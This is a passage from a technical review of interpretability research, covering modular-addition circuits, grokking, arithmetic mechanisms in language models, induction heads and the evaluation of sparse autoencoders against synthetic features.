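Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles gave it for 91.4%.

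They then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and standard. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. More surprisingly, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close.

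### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. Instead of examining individual neurons, they grouped all first-layer neurons with the same frequency and studied the shape that the group's inputs form over all pairs of numbers. Each neuron in such a group receives approximately

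cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are offsets that differ from neuron to neuron. They proved that if φ and φ′ are always equal, the shape is a flat disc, the one that the Pizza algorithm uses. If the two offsets are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under the conditions of their theorem, the Clock's shape, a bare circle, can't occur.

They downloaded one of the trained Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc in it as in a Pizza network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

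Their evidence is strong for what enters the first layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues measured how the final logits respond to the inputs, and on those measures their two example networks differed. Whether to count one algorithm or two depends partly on which stage of the computation researchers compare. Researchers still disagree about the algorithm even though they know the exact rule and can list every input to these networks, which suggests caution about similar claims for language models.

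### Why generalization is delayed

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and many accounts of grokking relied on that sum. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties that favour weights of exactly zero or matrices with a simple structure. Their networks still grokked addition modulo 97, even though the sum of squared weights sometimes grew as the networks generalized.

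They also derived how long the delay should be. While the error on the training data is large, it dominates each update, and the network memorizes. Once that error is almost zero, only the penalty still moves the weights, at a speed proportional to the step size α times the penalty's strength β. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/(αβ), so halving the penalty's strength doubles the delay. This holds only if the penalty favours a solution that generalizes. In one of their examples, recovering a list of numbers that are mostly zero, ordinary weight decay produced an abrupt change but not the right answer.

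Networks trained without any penalty often fail to grok. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this failure to rounding. A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each logit z by the sum of these values over all answers. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 9 and two wrong answers have −9 each. The loss is then ln(1 + 2e⁻¹⁸), or about 0.00000003. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number this small to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss is zero. The training signal for the right answer disappears, and learning stops.

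Networks reach this point because, once they get every training pair right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the logits, which changes none of the answers. Prieto and colleagues found that generalization stopped when the rounding errors began, and that this happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the training signal for the right answer to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. When they replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had only memorized went on to grok without any penalty. When they removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, the networks generalized without a long delay.

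In the same setting, the delay also depended on how the researchers encoded the numbers. The usual code gives each number its own input. With a random code of 14 binary digits per number, training and test accuracy rose together, so modular addition does not always produce grokking.

Rounding also explains "slingshots", in which the loss in grokking experiments sometimes stays near zero, jumps and falls again. Some researchers thought these jumps helped networks generalize. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu et al., 2026) reported that they disappear when the computer calculates only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes the mechanism. Adam, the usual training method, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. While rounding keeps the gradients near zero, that average shrinks. When an example's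 gradient returns, Adam divides it by a tiny number and takes a huge step.

Barron and colleagues rewrote the loss so that it never adds the tiny number to 1, and the jumps disappeared. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%. On a harder task without weight decay, computing a² + b² modulo 97, a single jump had cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%. So part of what researchers had studied as a feature of learning was an arithmetic error. The error probably matters less for language models, since Barron and colleagues note that such extreme confidence is uncommon in large-scale training.

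### Grokking outside the toy task

Grokking is less general than it first appeared, even within modular addition. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of sizes at which networks grok consistently shrinks as the modulus grows. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested showed delayed generalization in every one of the ten random starts.

Grokking, in which a network memorizes its training set long before it generalizes, is hard to define for language models. This delay can occur only if the network sees the same examples many times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models see each text about once, and that their training data are also mixed and partly redundant. Researchers therefore have to redefine grokking before they can look for it in language models.

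Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for delayed generalization by tracking when a model had seen particular phrases during training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and identified the shortest phrase in each that captures the difference. Generalization was delayed for all five grammatical phenomena they studied, but this isn't evidence that the delay has the same cause as in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network came to rely on a few frequencies as it generalized, whereas the language models' representations of grammar spread over more dimensions. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, however.

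### How language models add

In ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, the size of the answer matters as well as the remainder. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, add numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered between 77% and 98% of the problems correctly.

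Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number approximately as a combination of nine quantities. One is the number itself, and the other eight are the cosines and sines of its angle on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go around. They call this representation a helix because it circles while moving along a line. In the sum 27 + 45, for example, adding 7 and 5 on the circle of 10 gives a last digit of 2, and adding two odd numbers on the circle of 2 gives an even number. The circle of 100 and the line distinguish 72 from 62 and 82.

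To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the first number changed and replaced its internal vector for that number with the helix value of the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer.

| What they inserted | Increase in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own full vector | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine quantities) | 7.21 |
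| The nine most variable directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix has only nine quantities but preserves most of the effect of the full vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the original helix's success isn't just due to a flexible formula. On some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine most variable directions, so it is probably not the whole representation.

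Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence for the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The evidence therefore supports addition on circles more strongly than one particular method. Llama-3.1-8B also depended less on the helix for the sum than the other two models.

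### Periodic patterns are easy to find

The circles of 2, 5 and 10 are weak evidence that a network has learned arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers are common in writing, which may be enough to produce a pattern that repeats every ten.

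Researchers trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could find a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It did no better than chance for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the LSTM's pattern with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit had a distinct average vector, but individual numbers varied so much around these averages that the groups overlapped.

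Fu and colleagues list Nanda and colleagues' paper among those that inferred modular structure from such patterns. Their criticism applies to the first clue in that paper but not to the ablations, which tested what the network used. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement experiments protect their conclusion in a similar way.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. When an answer took up several tokens, each token had to be a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations developed reliably. When the answer fitted into one token, the training method and chance determined whether such representations developed. Having to compute remainders thus seems to favour circular representations in larger networks too.

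### Months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The toy results suggest a different method, rotating August by half a turn, because the question is arithmetic modulo 12 and language models represent the months in a circle.

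The main evidence comes from moving the result of one computation into another. Feucht and colleagues located the part of the model's activations that carries the answer at layer 18. When they moved this part from the problem 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model also kept 9 and 21 apart at this stage, although both correspond to September and a rotation around a circle of 12 would have put them in the same place.

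The method also explains some of the model's mistakes. On questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the test still recovered the correct sum (30 here) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. These neurons fall into groups that each handle one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers could change the model's answers about months by altering these periodic signals, but only after making them ten times stronger than usual, so other signals probably contribute.

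The toy network's mechanism partly matches Llama's. Both networks represent numbers periodically, combine several periods and assign groups of neurons to single periods. But the toy network's periods come from its modulus, while Llama's come from the decimal system, even when the question is about a cycle of 12. A researcher who had looked only at the circle of months could therefore reasonably have expected the wrong algorithm. The networks differ because training only on addition modulo 113 doesn't reward learning anything else, whereas a language model already has a general method for adding and can reuse it.

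Other work suggests that language models combine several methods. *Close enough?* (2026) describes findings that some models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and that errors in long sums tend to be off by one because noise disturbs the carry signal. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the evidence for algorithms like the Clock with the view that correct answers come from a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each favour some answers. The two views are partly compatible, because a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 2 follows a narrow rule, but a neuron reading a circle of 10 would respond in the same way.

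### Learning in context as gradient descent

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In the toy version, each prompt contains pairs of numbers or vectors, x and y, related by a linear rule. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to predict y for a new x.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can solve this task by imitating gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks in the first place. If a linear model starts with weights of zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives it the weights

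w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples. Its prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention head without the softmax computes a sum of the same form. It compares the current position with every earlier one by a dot product, then adds up the earlier positions' values, weighted by those dot products. If the head compares the x's and copies the y's, its output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

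Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.1, one step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction is 3. The attention head computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, and further layers can take further steps toward it. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25.

Such a construction shows only that attention could work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks on the task and found that the learned weights matched the construction, once they allowed for different weights that compute the same function. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to adjust for the shape of the error surface. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reviews later theoretical work showing that a simplified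 transformer trained on random linear problems learns to learn linear functions in context. Other researchers showed that transformers can implement other standard regression methods.

This is strong evidence about the toy network, because the prediction covered its weights as well as its answers. The evidence carries over less easily to language models. The toy network is trained only on regression problems, so imitating a regression method is all its training rewards, whereas language models learn to predict text, use softmax attention and receive examples as ordinary words. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* also questions whether basic attention is suited to in-context learning on general tasks.

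*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines this question for models trained on text. Good answers after a few examples wouldn't settle it, since any successful learning method would produce them. Changing the order of the examples is a more precise test. The sum in the one-step gradient descent formula is the same in any order, so a model that worked this way would give the same answer after the examples were shuffled.

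### Induction heads

The toy mechanism with the closest counterpart in language models is a simpler one, the induction head. This is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the head raises the logit of "Lovelace".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. The vector for "Lovelace" initially has no record of the word before it, so a head can't match the second "Ada" to it. A previous-token head in the first layer copies "Ada" into the vector at the position of "Lovelace". A head in the second layer can then match the second "Ada" to that copy and send "Lovelace" to the output. The paper's toy network consists only of two attention layers with one head each. Its task is to read pairs of items and labels and then give the label of an item that appears again.

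Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied the same mechanism in language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They found that induction heads form during a short period of training, in which the models also become much better at using earlier text. Both changes could have had a common cause, so they checked some alternatives. The shift didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it developed in the same way when they trained some of the small models on different data. After it, a model also became worse at predicting a word when the preceding word had earlier been followed by a different one, as expected from a mechanism that copies what came next last time.

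The division of labour between the two heads also appears in a trained language model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's attention departs from what token types alone would predict. Three induction heads are among the twenty with the largest departures, while the previous-token heads that feed them rank near the bottom. This fits the toy account, in which only the second head has to search the particular text for a match.

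Researchers use "in-context learning" for both completing a repeated phrase and working out a new task from examples, but the second is much harder. Another kind of head, the function vector head, may matter more for new tasks. Its output carries a compact code for the task, such as "give the opposite of this word", rather than a word to copy. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt looked for induction heads and function vector heads in language models that included seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the two are distinct but correlated mechanisms.

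The correlation makes the earlier evidence harder to interpret. If some heads behave partly like both kinds, disabling the strongest induction heads also disables some function vector heads, and a researcher may attribute the loss in performance to the wrong mechanism. A fair comparison requires disabling heads of one kind while sparing those that also score highly on the other. This problem couldn't have appeared in the two-layer toy network, because copying a label was enough to solve its task.

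## Testing interpretability tools against known features

Researchers can test an interpretability tool without a network to interpret. SynthSAEBench creates activations by adding up known directions, trains an SAE on the sums alone, and compares the SAE's dictionary with those directions.

The comparison needs separate scores for a latent's direction and its activations, because a latent can have exactly the right direction and still fail to activate on inputs that contain its feature.

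### Scoring a dictionary

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input:

R² = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²,

where a is an activation, â is the SAE's reconstruction of it, ā is the average activation and E is the average over samples. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average. It makes no use of the true features, so researchers can also compute it for a language model.

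The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair every latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then report the average over the pairs, called the matched cosine similarity.

For firing, they treat each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is really there, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. F1 combines them:

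F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose "dog" is active in 100 of 1,000 samples, and a latent fires on 90 samples, 72 of which contain "dog". Its precision is 72/90 = 0.80, its recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and its F1 is 0.76. Its accuracy of 95% is misleading because a latent that never fires would get 90%.

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

On the benchmark's 16,384 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents. They made the SAEs too small on purpose, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. They compared five designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

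- A standard SAE pays a penalty on the total activation of its latents.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input from a small group of latents, then from a larger group that includes the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary.
- A matching-pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time. After each pick it subtracts that latent's contribution and looks for the latent that best fits the remainder.

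The Matryoshka SAEs recovered the feature directions most accurately and had the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Logistic-regression probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an easier task because they were trained with labels for each feature. But their success shows that a linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly despite the overlap, so the SAEs' errors aren't due to information missing from the activations.

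Changing L0, the average number of active latents, doesn't close the gap. With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls. The best L0 for recovering feature directions also differs from the best L0 for detecting when features fire. In a later study, Chanin found that matched cosine similarity stayed high as L0 rose, while F1 declined past a certain point for most designs.

The matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly at recovering the features' directions and detecting when they fired. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs but raised it for matching pursuit, even as its directions and F1 got worse. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time to explain what remains of the input.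 When directions overlap heavily, some latent will nearly always point roughly along that remainder, whether or not its feature is active, so the method can explain more variance by using latents whose features are absent.

### Recovery rates depend on the test

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs as many latents as there were features, yet three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features. They also ran an easier version, still with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in which every feature was equally common. In that version, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, found 99.9% of the features.

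The recovery rate for SAEs ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the design and on how the researcher set the frequencies. Shi and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as measurements of one common rate, partly because researchers also use different matching rules.

An SAE's score for recovering known features depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE's two latents point along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Korznikov and colleagues count a feature as recovered if its similarity with any latent exceeds 0.8. By that rule, the SAE recovers one of the two features, or 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would recover both. Its matched cosine similarity is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

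Dictionary size also affects the scores. The matched score on SynthSAEBench averages over the 4,096 pairs, so an SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would score 1 despite recovering only a quarter of the 16,384 features. The similarity expected by chance also differs between the tests. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random latents has a similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature, compared with only about 0.13 for the closest of 4,096 in 768 dimensions.

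Even the ranking of designs can change between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, the Matryoshka SAEs came last, although they had beaten BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the benchmark's original experiments. The two teams used different scores and training settings. The original experiments may partly explain the change, since Matryoshka SAEs did worse there at low L0, where many of their latents never fired.

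### Absorption

In the four-feature experiment described earlier, an SAE learned an incorrect dictionary when one feature could be active only when its parent was. *A is for Absorption* calls this error absorption and includes a short proof that the sparsity penalty favours it.

Suppose the parent feature has direction f₁ and the child feature has direction f₂, where the two directions are at right angles and both features have strength 1. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction. In the alternative dictionary, the child's latent has the direction f₁ + f₂, and the parent's latent switches off whenever the child is active.

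| Input | Share of samples | Correct latents (parent, child) | Absorbed latents (parent, child) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The penalty is proportional to the average total activation, which is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 for the correct dictionary and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the absorbed one. If every direction must have length 1, the absorbing latent has to output 1.41 instead of 1, which raises the absorbed dictionary's total to 0.27, still below 0.30.

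Training doesn't have to jump from one dictionary to the other. Let the child's latent have the direction f₂ + δf₁, with the parent's latent reduced by δ whenever the child is active. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the average activation is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are active and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. Every small increase in δ lowers the penalty, so gradient descent can slide all the way to full absorption.

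The parent's latent still has exactly the right direction and a precision of 1, so a researcher who reads the examples on which it fires most strongly will see nothing wrong. But its recall is 0.8, and the inputs it misses all contain the child.

Absorption doesn't require fixed strengths or a strict hierarchy. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired weakly on some inputs with both features and not at all on others. Its activation was 0.22 when the parent had a strength of 1 and zero when the parent had a strength of 0.75. When the child was active without the parent 5% of the time, absorption was weaker but still occurred.

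To look for absorption in language models, the same team studied the first letter of a word, because they knew the right answer for every input. In one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

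Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from that latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent had taken over the letter information, as the toy model suggests.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which fits an explanation based on the sparsity penalty. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because a case counted only if the main latent was completely inactive and one other latent dominated. The paper describes the toy result as the same pattern its authors had seen in real SAEs, so the toy experiment seems to have explained an observation more than predicted it.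 The first-letter task has since become a standard test. *Tree SAE*, for example, uses it to evaluate a design meant for hierarchical features.

### Hedging

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features at right angles. The latent matched the more common feature if the two were independent, but if the rarer feature could be active only alongside the common one, the latent mixed the two, with about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the common one.

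The reconstruction loss causes it. Suppose the parent is active alone in 30% of samples and together with the child in 10%, and the SAE uses the same direction to read and to write. A latent that matches the parent exactly makes no error on the 30%, but it misses the child entirely on the 10%, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the child causes an error of 0.08 on the 30% and reduces the error on the 10% from 1 to 0.45. The average falls to

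0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the child never appears without the parent, so the mixed latent fires no more often than the correct one. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the second feature. Hedging therefore requires only correlated features and too few latents, and both conditions almost certainly hold for an SAE trained on a language model.

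Here the toy experiment did lead to a prediction that if an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding latents to the SAE should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents. They then measured how far the difference between the two versions' old latents lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They looked only at the directions that latents write, because absorption leaves the parent's written direction unchanged.

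The result was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at 4,096 and below. In one case, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used to link such files. The toy model contains parent and child features of this kind. Random directions are a lenient comparison because a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two learned changes may overlap more than chance even without hedging. The dependence on width is stronger evidence, because the toy model predicts it and absorption would produce the opposite trend.

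Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their small groups of latents have to reconstruct the input without the more specific ones. But a small group acts as a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In a toy model with one parent and three children, the two errors nearly cancelled when Chanin and colleagues gave the small group's loss a weight of 0.25. They don't expect one weight to work for every feature in a language model.

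### Random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the proxy scores that researchers use on language models can distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one. They trained SAEs with some weights kept at or near their random starting values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
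|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent identifies a property such as the language of a text, where random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris. In a fourth test, one language model described each latent from examples, and another used the description to predict where the latent fires. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values.

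These results are a serious problem for the scores, but they don't mean that SAEs learn nothing. Across three layers in two language models, full training gave significantly better results in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The most successful control was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these latents had plenty of room to turn towards real features. Raising the minimum to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 maximum to 0.31, reduced the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

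The editing score has a high floor as well. It averages success at changing the targeted fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one control with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance still got 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE. A small difference on this test is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Shi and colleagues note that random dictionaries fall further behind when the test is to control a specific task by changing only a few latents.

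Scores can also look good because they average over thousands of latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, weighted latents by how much they contribute to the total activation on an input. In a typical SAE, the ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of this total, and in some SAEs over 30%. The latents with the largest contributions were systematically harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of one another. They barely affect an equal-weight average over tens of thousands of latents, although they are the ones an explanation is most likely to mention.

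### Auditing the benchmarks

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models, includes two scores that should measure much the same thing. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that class loses more accuracy than classifiers for the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When Chanin and colleagues adjusted their Matryoshka SAEs in 2025, they found that the two scores were highest at different settings and couldn't explain why.

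In 2026, Chanin checked the scores against known features. He built synthetic versions of TPP, SCR and sparse probing (classification from a few latents) and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, spanning five designs at seven L0 levels. He also included an oracle, an artificial SAE whose latents are the 4,096 most common true features and fire exactly when those features are present, so a sound score should rank it first.

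At its standard setting of ten removed latents, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle stores the unwanted feature in a single latent, so the other nine removals can only destroy other information. That explanation would also fit the results of removing more latents. The table shows each score's rank correlation with matched cosine similarity.

| Score | Few latents | Many latents |
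|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

The sparse-probing row covers combinations of features that the SAEs were large enough to represent. In probes for single features using 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Even the best of the three scores is therefore poor at distinguishing good SAEs from better ones.

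The synthetic tests only imitate the originals, and "professions" made of random directions may behave differently from real ones. But Chanin also ran the original tests on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at many points during training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell over training, which would mean that SAEs get worse the longer they train. When he repeated TPP with 50 latents on one unchanged SAE, the standard deviation was 23% of the mean. He recommends against using either score. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable, with a variation of 0.2%.

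Two other tests in the collection, automatically describing latents and editing facts, need natural language, so he couldn't check them against synthetic features.

### What a failure or a pass means

No SAE design came close to perfect recovery on SynthSAEBench, even though every feature there is a single direction, as SAEs assume. Because that assumption holds, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the shortfall to the designs themselves.

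The strength of this argument depends on whether the synthetic data is easier than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it is, because its features are independent. But it is probably harder in one respect, because its features overlap more. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each feature has a similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, where the overlap is meant to resemble a language model's. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features were recoverable, so the other designs did fail at a solvable problem, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would fail as badly with less overlap.

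Passing a toy test is harder to interpret than failing one. On real activations, TopK SAEs with random parts scored close to fully trained ones, as the other designs did, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage in the toy test was an artifact of the simplified data. But they base this on the same scores that their controls had shown to be unreliable, and those scores can't show whether TopK recovers more of a language model's features than its rivals do.

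SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally. This agreement makes the benchmark more credible for comparing SAE designs. But its designers knew these patterns beforehand, and some of the evidence for them comes from SAEBench, which includes the TPP and SCR metrics.

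Assuming that every feature has exactly one direction makes a failure informative, but it also limits what a pass can show. Some features of language models aren't single directions. The months of the year, for example, lie on a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, and an SAE might cover that circle with two latents, twelve or several dozen. A benchmark built on this assumption can't show how many latents an SAE will use, or what number should count as correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limit and recommend using synthetic data to find and diagnose faults before testing the surviving designs on language models. Researchers have also tried SAEs on networks that play board games and on deliberately sparse language models, where training produces the activations but part of the right answer is still known.

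## Networks between toy and real: compiled, game-playing and deliberately sparse models

A synthetic benchmark such as SynthSAEBench gives researchers every feature but contains no network. Researchers studying a language model trained on ordinary text have no known correct answer to check their findings against. Several kinds of network lie between these two cases. Each has more realistic data or training than the benchmark, and researchers still know part of the correct answer.

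| Network | What researchers know | What is natural | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | The purpose of every weight | The transformer design | The weights and the task |
| Transformer trained to contain a circuit | Which part performs which step | Weights that come from gradient descent | The training objective, and a single small task |
| Board-game model | The board after every move | The network's own representation | Narrow data with exact rules |
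| Language model with few active neurons | Which neurons are active and what each one adds | Features learned from text | The limit on active neurons, and simple stories |
| Language model with few nonzero weights | Which components connect to which | Features learned from text or code | The limit on connections |

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes a layer of neurons, and one that collects information from other positions becomes an attention head.

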